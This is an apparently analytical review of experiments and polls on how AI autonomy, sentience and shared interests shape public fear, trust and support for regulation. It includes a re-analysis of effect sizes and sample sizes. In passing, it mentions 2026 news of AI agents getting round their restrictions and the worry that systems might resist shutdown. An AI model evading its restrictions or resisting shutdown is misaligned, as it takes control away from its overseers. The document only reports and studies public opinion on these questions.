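Each experiment concerned Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and searches for information. To decide how to describe it, Pauketat and colleagues first ran three pilot studies with 374 people, who associated autonomy with free will, independence from others, self-control, making one's own choices and changing one's own goals. The autonomous Corion can therefore turn itself on at any time and acts completely independently. In a short story about it, a cool breeze lowers the temperature of the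 room, and Corion turns itself on, abandons its calculations and reads about wind and heat. The Corion without autonomy stays off until someone turns it on for a new calculation.

The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the same breeze and stays content long afterwards, while the non-sentient Corion feels nothing. Experiment 1 varied only autonomy and Experiment 2 only sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 varied both, so participants read that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

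All participants in the first two experiments then read about Corion's day at work, when its boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime while its colleagues stop. Participants rated Corion's mind and their agreement, from 1 to 7, with three statements about the harmfulness of AI in general, such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". The average of these three agreement ratings measured perceived harm. The later experiments largely followed the same procedure.

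| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | d = 0.28 | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | d = 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | d ≈ 0.24 | Not significant |
| 4 | 1,451 | d ≈ 0.11 | Not significant |

Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience did so only in Experiment 2, when participants read nothing explicit about autonomy. (The autonomy text did not change support for bans on advanced AI in any of them.)

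Describing Corion as sentient made it seem more threatening in Experiment 2 but not in Experiments 3 and 4. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience may have seemed threatening in Experiment 2 because readers assumed that a sentient Corion would also be autonomous. In that experiment, reading that Corion was sentient raised its perceived autonomy by a d of 1.64. The increase was only about 0.4 in Experiments 3 and 4, where participants also read whether Corion was autonomous. An exploratory analysis of Experiment 4 gave some support to this explanation. The researchers had also wondered whether the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" had confused people in Experiment 3, but removing the labels in Experiment 4 did not restore sentience's effect on perceived threat.

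Autonomy affected perceived harm more consistently than sentience did. This is easy to miss in the paper's abstract, which reports that sentience changed people's reactions more than autonomy did on average. That average covers seven outcomes, including how much mind people saw in Corion and how well they thought AI should be treated.

### How large is the effect?

For Experiments 3 and 4, Pauketat and colleagues report the size of the effect as partial eta squared (η²). This is the share of the variation in people's answers that autonomy accounts for, leaving aside whatever the other parts of the design account for. It was about 0.01 in Experiment 3 and 0.003 in Experiment 4, or about a third of one per cent. For two groups of similar size, it converts to d as follows:

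d ≈ 2 × √(η² / (1 − η²))

The figure of 0.003 gives a d of about 0.11. For Experiment 3, the published 0.01 is rounded down from about 0.014, which gives 0.24. If answers follow a bell curve, d can also be turned into a probability:

P = Φ(d / √2)

P is the chance that a random person who read about the autonomous Corion rates AI as more harmful than a random person who read about the other Corion. Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. P is about 58% in Experiment 1 and about 53%, barely above even, in Experiment 4, the largest.

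Averaging the three effects, with more weight for the larger samples, gives a d of about 0.16 and a probability of about 55%. Chance could plausibly explain the differences between the three estimates, including the apparent decline from 0.28 to 0.11. The effect is small but probably real, since it pointed the same way in all three preregistered experiments.

The effect on perceived harm is even smaller relative to the change in perceived autonomy that produced it. In Experiment 1, participants rated the autonomous Corion's autonomy at 74.7 out of 100 and the other Corion's at 11.6, a d of 3.2. Few descriptions of a real product could change perceived autonomy that much. Perceived harm rose by about half a point on the seven-point scale, so each standard deviation of perceived autonomy added less than a tenth of a standard deviation of perceived harm.

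That ratio probably understates how threatening an autonomous machine seems. Pauketat and colleagues asked people how autonomous Corion was, but they asked about the harmfulness of AI as a whole, not of Corion itself. Someone can find one machine alarming without changing their mind about AI in general, so the effect on fear of Corion could have been much larger.

The same text also made people more considerate towards AI. In Experiment 1, it raised agreement that, for example, robots and AIs deserve respect (d = 0.44). If anything, reading about an autonomous machine increased consideration for AI more than fear of it.

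### Problems with the design

All four experiments used the same fictional machine, Corion, and some of its other features may matter as much as its autonomy. Corion changes its goal from calculations to reading about the weather, which is odd but not very threatening. An AI that changed its goal to acquiring money might have produced a far larger effect. The story about the boss could also have influenced the answers, because an assistant that sets its own goals and has just suffered an injustice has, in human terms, a motive for revenge. Both versions included this story, but the injustice might seem more dangerous when the assistant can act on it.

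Experiment 1 also had no group that read a neutral description of the Corion. The version without autonomy can never turn itself on and does not act independently of others, which makes it seem unusually safe. The difference could therefore arise partly because this version reassured people, rather than because the autonomous one alarmed them.

The main weakness here is that the harm statements do not mention loss of control. There is some evidence, though, that people who agree with such statements also have graver fears. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) combined three similar statements with a fourth, "AI is likely to cause human extinction", using answers from 1,099 US adults in the 2023 AIMS supplement. The four statements had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.88, which implies an average correlation of about 0.65 between pairs.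 People who see AI as harmful in general are therefore more likely to expect extinction, but the two beliefs are far from identical. Average agreement was 5.07 out of 7 for harm to future generations and 3.86 for extinction.

Even extinction could result from misuse rather than loss of control. The AIMS supplement included a more direct statement about control, "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". Anthis and colleagues report that 57.2% agreed with it, while 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Some people probably agreed with both. Varying a machine's autonomy and then asking participants about control in these words would be a more direct test than any of the Corion experiments.

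In Experiment 4, Pauketat and colleagues excluded everyone who failed an attention check. They report 114 exclusions from the group who read that Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient, but only 9, 22 and 21 from the autonomous, sentient and combined groups. The 114 is probably a misprint. If it is correct, Experiment 4 has a more serious problem, because that group lost nearly a quarter of its 496 people, and those who remained might have differed from the other groups in patience or education. Such a difference could easily produce a d of 0.11, or hide a larger effect.

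The reported exclusions do not match the totals, however. Pauketat and colleagues recruited 1,530 people, lost 13 to a technical error and analysed 1,451, which leaves 66 exclusions, not 166. The numbers add up exactly if the "neither" group lost 14 people. Its final size, 382, was also close to that of the other three groups, which is consistent with similar losses in each. In that case, the exclusions were few and fairly even across groups, and they are not a good reason to dismiss the result. A better reason for caution is that the effect in this experiment was only just significant (p = 0.043). If autonomy made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4 times in 100.

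### Do people who see goals in AI expect extinction?

*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports that people who attributed more mind to language models tended to see AI as less threatening and less of an existential risk. This is the opposite of what one might expect if autonomy makes AI seem more threatening. However, the correlations are for an overall measure of mind, and a more direct test would be whether people who credit today's AI with goals of its own worry more about extinction. The AIMS supplement contains both questions, but the paper did not report the correlation between them and left the relationship to future research.

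This may be because the measure averages 14 capacities, several of which are reassuring, such as being friendly with humans, upholding human values and maintaining human-safe goals. Only three concern independent aims: seeking power, having their own motivations and deciding their own goals. A person can therefore get a high score mostly by thinking of language models as rational and well behaved. People who like AI may also rate it highly on every capacity.

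A factor analysis in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* supports treating these capacities separately. Ratings of AI as seeking power, having its own motivations and deciding its own goals clustered in a factor the paper calls "self-direction", with loadings of 0.86, 0.85 and 0.74. A loading indicates how closely a rating follows a factor. The rating for maintaining human-safe goals had a loading of −0.12 on self-direction and 0.87 on a separate factor for thinking and relating to people. So people who see AI as more self-directed could be more afraid of extinction, even though people who attribute more of a mind to AI overall are less afraid.

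The survey data are public, so researchers could check this without a new survey. They should probably analyze "deciding their own goals" separately from "seeking power", because saying that AI can seek power is already partly a judgment about how dangerous it is.

Between 2021 and 2023, the US public became more worried about AI without seeing noticeably more intention in it, which is another reason to doubt that perceived goals account for most of that worry. Anthis and colleagues found that the share of US adults who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7%, and the share who thought it might harm future generations rose from 69.2% to 74.7%. Respondents' mean rating of how far the average AI has intentions did not change significantly, and was about 4 out of 10 in 2023. These figures are averages from different groups of respondents, so they could hide changes in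 individuals.

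## When a machine's apparent mind raises trust

People trusted a self-driving car more when it had a woman's name and voice, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people feared machines that seem to have minds. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) randomly assigned 100 people in a driving simulator to one of three cars. One group drove an ordinary car. Another had a car that could control its own steering and speed, which an experimenter explained to them from a script. The last group had the same self-driving car, but it was named Iris, given a female gender, and explained itself in a recorded human voice using much the same script.

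After a drive of about six minutes, participants rated from 0 to 10 how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. The ordinary car averaged 2.63, the unnamed self-driving car 5.86 and Iris 7.30. On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit all but one of them. The researchers recorded heart rates and had students judge from video how startled each person looked, then combined these reactions with answers to eight questions about trust. On the combined measure, people trusted the unnamed self-driving car more than the ordinary one (d = 0.93), and Iris more than the unnamed one (d = 0.48).

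The comparison between the two self-driving cars is the more useful one. One trust question asked how willing people were to give up control to the car, which makes little sense for a car that cannot take control. But the two halves of the trust measure disagree about Iris. People riding with Iris reacted more calmly to the crash than people in the unnamed car (d = 0.68), yet in the questionnaire they did not report significantly more trust. A friendly voice may calm someone in a crash without changing their opinion of the car's driving. (General Motors, which would presumably like people to trust such cars, paid for part of the research.)

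Waytz and colleagues also use "trust" narrowly, to mean confidence that a machine will do its job well. They predict that a "warbot" would seem "more lethal and sinister" if it appeared able to think and plan. On this view, an apparent mind makes a machine seem more competent, and the machine's purpose determines whether people find that comforting.

### Betting on a robot

In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (2024), Oudah, Makovi and colleagues tested Agency and Experience separately with two economic games. In the dictator game, a player may give any part of a sum of money to a partner, who has no say. In the trust game, the experimenters triple whatever the player gives, and the partner then decides how much to send back. Giving is generous in the dictator game, but in the trust game it is largely a bet that the partner will return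 a fair share.

In one experiment, 730 people in the United States played economic games with robots represented by six faces, from very machine-like to very human. People gave more money to faces rated higher on Agency in the trust game, and to faces rated higher on Experience in the dictator game. Six faces is a very small sample, though, and the faces may have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness.

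Oudah and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 150 new participants, in which they changed the robot's description instead of its face. They told participants whether the robot was capable of "planning actions and exercising self-control" and whether it could feel pain. People sent more in the trust game to a robot that could plan and control itself, whether or not it could feel pain. They gave more in the dictator game to a robot that could feel pain, whether or not it could plan.

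This is good evidence that describing a machine as having agency can raise trust in it. However, the description combined planning with self-control, as the original Agency scale does, and people might expect a partner with self-control to resist keeping all the money. Nothing in the description suggested that the robot had goals of its own or could disobey anyone. The robots that people found threatening in the experiment by Złotowski and colleagues could ignore human commands, so the two results are compatible.

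### Taking advice from ChatGPT

For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After answering, participants saw advice attributed to ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time, roughly as often as the people receiving it. When it contradicted them, they switched 58% of the time.

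Participants also rated ChatGPT on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning, deciding and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. The average ratings were 59.4 out of 100 for intelligence and 12.3 for experience. People who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence took its advice more often, while those who rated it higher on experience did so somewhat less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an AI with emotions may seem volatile or biased. The study did not vary what people believed about ChatGPT, so some may have rated it as intelligent because they already trusted it.

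People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25), but they were, if anything, slightly less likely to take its advice (r = −0.10). With Iris, by contrast, the voice changed people's reactions more clearly than their stated trust. Survey answers about trust in AI may therefore be a poor guide to what people will let an AI do.

People can also see a machine as a friend and a threat at once. Dang and Liu (2021), in *Robots are friends as well as foes*, presented American and Chinese participants with robots that had either high or low mental abilities, and measured how much the participants saw robots as an "ally" and as an "enemy". Participants were more ambivalent about the robots with high mental abilities, and Americans were more ambivalent than Chinese participants. On a single scale from trust to fear, someone who felt both strongly would probably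 have landed in the middle and looked indifferent.

### Whose side is the machine on?

Perhaps people take a machine's apparent agency as competence when it seems to share their interests and as danger when it does not, much as a brilliant lawyer reassures her client and alarms the other side.

Both halves of this idea have some support in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* by McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), which reports nine studies with 3,300 participants. People saw AI systems that operate without human direction as more competent, and systems whose interests match those of humans as warmer, meaning friendlier and more trustworthy. McKee and colleagues call this match "interdependence", by which they mean shared interests rather than people and machines relying on each other.

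If the explanation is right, autonomy should make people more comfortable with an AI that serves them and less comfortable with one that does not. *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) varied an AI's autonomy separately from whether it serves people. The main outcome was belief in conspiracy theories about AI, which describe an unusual but relevant kind of threat. In the first survey, five of the ten statements described people using AI for sinister ends, and five described AI itself as sinister, for instance collecting information "to monitor and control humanity". Respondents hardly distinguished between the two kinds (r = 0.78).

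In that survey of 300 Americans, people who saw AI as more autonomous believed more of these theories (r = 0.32), and people who thought AI shared human interests believed fewer (r = −0.19). The two perceptions were almost unrelated (r = 0.04), so people who saw AI as autonomous did not generally assume that it was against them.

Three experiments then described a fictional AI, either ShopWise, which recommends products in a shopping app, or ChatBanker, which answers questions in a banking app. In the autonomous versions, ShopWise needs no instructions from users, and ChatBanker can personalise its answers without asking them for information. Each AI served either its users or the company behind it. The table gives effect sizes (d) calculated from the published averages.

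| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy: conspiracy beliefs | Autonomy: threat to society | Shared interests: conspiracy beliefs | Shared interests: threat to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopWise, US | 400 | 0.59 | 0.36 | −0.41 | −0.19 |
| ChatBanker, US | 400 | 0.35 | 0.12 | −0.33 | −0.31 |
| ShopWise, US and China | 797 | 0.43 | 0.27 | −0.47 | −0.56 |

Autonomy made people more suspicious of an AI and shared interests made them less suspicious, and the two effects were mostly additive. No experiment found a significant overall interaction, so there was no clear sign that the effect of autonomy depended on whom the AI served. Autonomy's average effect on conspiracy beliefs was at least 0.35 in every experiment. It would have been near zero if autonomy had reassured people about an AI on their side and alarmed them about one that was not, because the two reactions would have tended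 to cancel out.

Those effects are well above the d of about 0.16 for perceived harm in the Corion experiments, but privacy probably explains some of the gap. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions of autonomy raised the possibility of privacy invasions. People could reasonably suspect a shopping app of spying if it predicts what they want before they tell it, even if they think it has no will of its own. The autonomy described is also milder than choosing one's own goals.

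Americans believed more of the conspiracy theories than Chinese participants did, and a follow-up analysis linked this to Americans' greater concern about privacy. The effect of autonomy did not differ significantly between the countries, but shared interests reduced conspiracy beliefs far more in China (d ≈ 0.8) than in the United States (d ≈ 0.2). The description of ShopWise also had a larger effect on Chinese participants' ratings of whether it shared users' interests, so they may have believed the description more readily. Many Americans may doubt that any shopping app puts its customers first. The samples also differed in education, with about 92% of the Chinese participants having at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 57% of the Americans. Autonomy and shared interests may combine somewhat differently in the two countries, as there was a small three-way interaction with country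 (p = 0.014).

Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) found a similar pattern for trust in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*. They gave 400 US residents ten tokens each for a trust game and told them that the other player was either a human or an AI agent. They also described this player as a "partner" who wants what is best for you or an "opponent" who wants what is best for themselves, with a skill rating of 1/10 or 10/10. On average, people sent 6.32 tokens to AI partners and 6.31 to human partners, but only 3.47 to AI opponents and 4.85 to human opponents. People were therefore especially wary of a self-interested AI.

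Skill raised the amount sent from 4.89 to 5.56 tokens across all players. This effect did not differ significantly between partners and opponents (p = 0.80), even though one would expect people to send less to a skilled opponent, who should be better at keeping the money. With only about 50 people in each version, and tokens worth a penny each, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, as in the conspiracy experiments, whose side the machine was on mattered a great deal but did not seem to reverse the effect of its abilities.

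### Trust in one machine, fear of all of them

An alternative explanation is that the trust experiments asked about a single car, robot or chatbot, whereas many of the threat experiments asked about robots or AI as a whole, and people can feel differently about the two. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people trusted automated decisions more when the question named a field such as justice or public health than when it mentioned only "AI".

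This probably explains some of the conflict, but the conspiracy experiments suggest that it cannot explain all of it. The statements in those experiments named individual products, ShopWise and ChatBanker, and autonomy still made people more suspicious of them.

The experiments also varied different parts of agency. Trust rose when a machine seemed intelligent, skilled or able to plan and control itself. Threat rose when it acted without instructions or could ignore them. In the first survey by Zhao and colleagues, perceived intelligence did not correlate significantly with conspiracy beliefs (r = 0.09) or perceived threat to society (r = 0.05), but autonomy correlated with both. People may find a capable machine reassuring and an independent one worrying. This explanation fits the current evidence better than either of the others alone. The two qualities could also interact. *Beyond the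 Machine*, a theoretical paper, proposes that competence builds trust in a tool people can control but may seem threatening in an autonomous actor.

Most of the evidence on trust also comes from systems that only make recommendations, as *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out. A person can ignore bad advice about the population of Colombia. An agent that sends emails or changes files also raises the question of whether it should have acted at all, which is closer to what matters for loss of control.

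A better experiment would describe one AI agent that can act on a user's behalf. It would randomly vary whether the agent sets its own goals or waits for instructions, and whether its interests match the user's, while keeping its stated level of skill the same. All participants would answer the same questions about this agent and about AI in general: how well it would do the job, how much harm it might cause and whether people could stop it. If trust depends on shared interests, autonomy should raise trust in the agent when its interests match the user's and lower it when they conflict. If the answers depend on whether the question is about this agent or AI in general, autonomy should raise both trust in the agent and fear of AI in general, whatever the agent's interests. If independence itself worries people, they should fear the agent more when it sets its own goals, even if its interests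 match the user's.

The experiment would have to be large. If autonomy has an effect as small as in the Corion experiments (d ≈ 0.16), about 1,200 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a complete reversal of that effect between the friendly and unfriendly agents. If shared interests only cancelled the effect, the same chance of detecting the difference would require about 4,900 participants.

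## From perceived risk to support for AI policy

People who see AI as harmful are much more likely to want governments to slow it down or ban parts of it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* measures this link using about 1,100 US adults' answers to the 2023 AIMS supplement. Support for slowing AI is the average of three ratings, from 1 to 7, of statements such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". Support for bans is the average of three more ratings, on banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans, and sentient AI. Average support was somewhat above the midpoint of 4 for both slowing AI (4.79) and bans (4.71).

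### How strongly risk and trust predict support

The researchers used regression, which estimates how support changes with one factor among people who are alike on the others. The coefficients below are in standard deviations. For example, the 0.49 means that if two people match on trust, age, income, politics and the other factors, but one is a standard deviation higher on perceived risk, that person will tend to be 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI. The correlations don't adjust for the other factors.

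| Predictor | Slowing: correlation | Slowing: coefficient | Bans: correlation | Bans: coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.14 | −0.26 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.46 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor of policy support. Alone, it accounts for about 36% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 41% for bans (the squared correlations). Gender, age, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI together account for only 8% and 6%, respectively.

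Trust in government is practically uncorrelated with support for regulating AI, although the paper's abstract reports that people with higher trust favour regulation. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies (r = 0.50) and AI systems (r = 0.39), and both of those go with less support for restrictions. Higher trust in government goes with more support for restrictions only when trust in companies and AI is held constant. The measure also mixes trust with beliefs about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When the researchers used only the question about trust itself, the coefficients fell to 0.08.

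Trust in AI companies no longer predicts support for bans once the statistical model includes perceived risk. The researchers suggest trust may matter mainly because people who trust the companies see less risk.

They also acknowledge that they could not test causation. Someone who already wants AI banned may rate it as harmful for that reason, and a general dislike of technology could produce both answers. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would inflate the correlations. The survey allows a rough check on this tendency because it included both "I support" and "I oppose" versions of the statement about regulation that slows AI. The "support" version averaged 4.90, so the "oppose" version would have averaged 3.10 if everyone had answered consistently, but it averaged 3.40. Some people did agree with both, but this seems too small a problem to explain a correlation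 of 0.6.

### Why autonomy raised perceived harm but not support for bans

If fear of AI causes support for bans, anything that raises the fear should also raise the support. The Corion experiments seem to contradict this, because Pauketat and colleagues found that autonomy raised perceived harm but not support for bans. Yet within each experiment, people who saw more harm in AI were also more likely to support bans, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.58.

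These results contradict each other less than they seem to, because any real effect on support for bans would have been very small. If autonomy affects support only through perceived harm, and the correlation between harm and support is entirely causal, the expected effect on support is the effect on harm multiplied by that correlation.

In Experiment 1 this gives an expected effect of 0.28 × 0.51, or about 0.14. The observed effect was close, at 0.12, but with 254 participants it was far from significant (p = 0.335). The table repeats the calculation for the other two experiments, with effects in standard deviations. The last column gives about how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the expected effect.

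| Experiment | Expected effect on ban support | Size of observed effect | People per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 127 | 800 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 370 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 0.06 | Below 0.01 | 725 | 4,000 |

All three experiments were much too small to detect the expected effect reliably. Each had a 20% to 31% chance of detecting it, so all three would miss it about 43% of the time even if it were real. Their non-significant results are therefore poor evidence that the effect doesn't exist.

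The three experiments are slightly more informative together. Weighted by sample size, the observed effects average at most 0.03, whereas the multiplication gives an expected average of about 0.08. The margin of error is about ±0.08, so the true effect is probably smaller than expected, but it may not be zero.

The effect is probably smaller, because the multiplication treats a correlation as wholly causal. If half of the correlation exists because some people dislike AI and so agree with anything negative about it, the expected effects also fall by half. Detecting the effect in Experiment 4 would then take about 16,000 people per group, since halving an effect quadruples the sample needed.

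The bans themselves were also a poor match for the fear. One statement proposed a global ban on "the development of AI-enhanced humans" and another concerned sentience in AI. Someone alarmed by an assistant that switches itself on and changes its own goals has no obvious reason to want a ban on enhancing humans. They might well support a rule that every AI system must have a working off switch, but nobody asked them about one. (In Experiment 1, dropping the statement about sentience did not change the conclusions.)

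Sentience had a much less stable effect on support for bans. It raised support in Experiment 2 (d = 0.30), lowered it in Experiment 3 (d ≈ −0.15) and made no difference in Experiment 4. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people may have reacted differently because ChatGPT arrived between Experiments 2 and 3, or because autonomy and sentience were labelled separately. Another possibility is that a sentient machine inspires sympathy as well as fear. In Experiment 3 the sentient Corion made people more inclined to think AI should be treated well, and that sympathy may have made some of them reluctant to support a ban.

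Whatever the explanation, autonomy seems unlikely to change opinion on policy much by raising perceived harm. Multiplying its average effect on perceived harm (0.16) by the AIMS coefficient for bans (0.59) gives an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, or 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, even with a description as extreme as Corion's.

### Do people fear AI or the people using it?

Support for regulating AI is high in the United States. If perceived autonomy contributes little to it, something else must contribute more, and fear of misuse is an obvious candidate. A person who expects criminals to use AI for fraud, or governments to use it for surveillance, can want strict rules while thinking of AI as a tool.

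Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, has the most direct comparison. It asked Americans which concerned them more. In the release's wording, 52% chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% chose "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion. The poll followed a summer of news about AI agents that had got round their restrictions, so the timing should, if anything, have increased the share choosing agents.

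In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Only 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents, so at least 53% of Americans support the standards without regarding autonomous agents as the greater concern.

Those people may still worry about autonomous AI, since the question made even those who were very worried about both threats choose one. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, far more than the 33% who chose the agents. Some of the difference must come from people who fear agents but fear humans more, and some probably comes from people who expect humans to threaten our survival by using AI, for instance to make a biological weapon.

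CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, asked about worries separately and found that most Americans worried that AI models "will act on their own to harm people". Only a third puts this fear first when asked to choose between it and misuse. These results answer different questions, and a campaigner could quote the first to show that the public fears rogue AI or the second to show that it does not.

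People can also want AI regulation because they fear for jobs, even if they don't expect machines to disobey anyone. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September, about eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the US government, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks, which he imagined "running up and down I-35, loading and unloading" all day and night. Those trucks would be autonomous in the engineers' sense but would do exactly what their owners wanted.

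"Keeping AI under human control" is also a vague phrase. To an AI safety researcher it suggests preventing systems from resisting shutdown, while others may take it to mean that a person rather than a program should decide who gets a mortgage. Questions about priorities are easy to agree to because they don't ask people to give anything up. The Quinnipiac question on safety standards is harder to agree to because it mentions slower development as a downside.

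### How the question changes the answer

The polls differ on how much AI regulation Americans want, mostly because they offer different choices. AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it was too slow. But people who think AI is developing too quickly may not support a law to slow it down.

The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what US companies should do. Thirty per cent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% wanted to slow down. According to the CBS News headline, too, Americans want to slow development but not stop it. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on development until safety is proven. The difference may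 reflect the options offered rather than a softening of opinion, since people who would support a pause when asked about it alone may prefer a slowdown when that is also an option.

AIMS respondents rated each policy separately and could support several that would make little sense together, so the average of 4.71 for bans doesn't mean that most Americans prefer a ban. Support for slowing AI and support for banning parts of it correlated at 0.64, so many people probably treated them as two ways of expressing the same concern.

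The summer's news may not have changed opinion much. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March, before the OpenAI incident. But this is only weak evidence about how the incident affected fear of losing control, because people could reasonably become more afraid of rogue agents without expecting one to affect their daily lives.

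### Distrust of companies and governments

Distrust of the companies developing AI could also lead people to support regulation, whether or not they think AI can have plans of its own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. People who think a chemical company cuts corners want it inspected for the same reason.

The AIMS regression moderately supports this idea. Each additional standard deviation of trust in companies was associated with 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI, but this fell to 0.14 when the model included perceived risk. For bans, the figure fell from 0.11 to a value indistinguishable from zero. Distrust of companies may therefore affect support partly by making AI seem riskier. Distrust would then be a cause of perceived risk more than a competing explanation for support, and agency would still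 be unnecessary to explain it.

Distrust of government should reduce support for AI policy, since people who think the government is incompetent or corrupt have less reason to put it in charge of AI. Americans have little confidence in their politicians on AI. AP-NORC found that 31% approved of how President Trump was handling it, and Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job.

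Large majorities still want the government to act. They may distrust the companies even more, or have a different kind of authority in mind. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations to determine the development of advanced AI. AI companies came fourth. The safety standards in the Quinnipiac question were also "independent", which may have made them more popular than rules written by Congress would have been.

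Party loyalty may also be starting to matter. In the 2023 AIMS data, political orientation did not predict support for slowing AI, and conservatives were slightly more in favour of bans. In September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly. The surveys asked different questions, so this does not prove a change. But Trump had publicly opposed slowing AI down by then, and people often take cues from politicians they like or dislike. Similar shares of both parties still wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

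Using AI doesn't seem to remove worry about it. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, half of Americans described themselves as worried in August 2026, as did 48% of those who use AI every day. In the same survey, 59% said AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. Each option included a reason, so someone who wants strict regulation because they distrust the companies would still have had to choose the one about risk.

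### Losing control by depending on AI

People can also feel that they are losing control to a machine that has no goals of its own. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked 1,198 people in the United Kingdom to imagine how their country handles tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. Each person read one randomly assigned description for each subject. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work slowly and making mistakes, others had an AI system doing it faster and more cheaply, and the rest added a warning to the favourable account of AI.

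The descriptions contained three kinds of warning. In those about dependency, the government had laid off so many officials that the rest could hardly check the AI's decisions, and going back to human processing was barely possible. In those about contestability, citizens had great difficulty challenging a decision. In those about assessability, nobody knew how the AI reached its decisions because the manufacturer would not reveal how it worked.

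Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with two statements about control, such as "In this country, we are losing control over the important decisions of government". They also rated their trust in the government and said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount.

| Description | Perceived loss of control (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
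| AI with benefits only | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and poor contestability | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits and poor assessability | 5.43 |

Even the wholly favourable description of AI made people feel less in control, although it also raised their trust in the government from 3.21 to 3.71. The warnings reduced people's sense of control much more. With the warning about dependency, perceived loss of control was 1.29 points higher than with human officials, and about 0.93 of those points came from the warning. The share of people above the midpoint of the loss-of-control scale was 45.4% with human officials and 81.6% with the dependency warning.

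Preferences also changed, and between 65.6% and 70.5% of people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI. Perceived loss of control and support for a policy therefore changed together in this experiment, whereas autonomy and support for bans did not in the Corion studies. The AI in these descriptions only checks forms, assesses claims and calculates risk scores, without disobeying anyone or having desires of its own.

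The difference in effect sizes doesn't show that dependence matters several times as much as autonomy. Wuttke and colleagues told participants almost outright that control had been lost. In the tax version, the authority was "at the mercy of the AI system", and the warning about contestability described the AI as an "anonymous machine". Participants then responded to two statements about control, one of which was that "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect their lives. Some of the large effect may therefore come from participants recognising what they had just read. By contrast, the Corion text never suggested that AI in general was harmful, so participants had to make that connection themselves.

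The policy question was also much closer to the text. Participants were asked whether "this state" should use more or less AI just after reading that it used more than was good for it. Even the favourable description reduced the share who wanted more AI from 45.4% to 23%, which Wuttke and colleagues interpret as people feeling that the state now had enough. Such answers don't establish that the same people would vote to slow down AI companies. The experiment also had no version in which the government came to depend on something other than AI, such as a private contractor that had taken over all its tax records. People might have objected to that almost as much.

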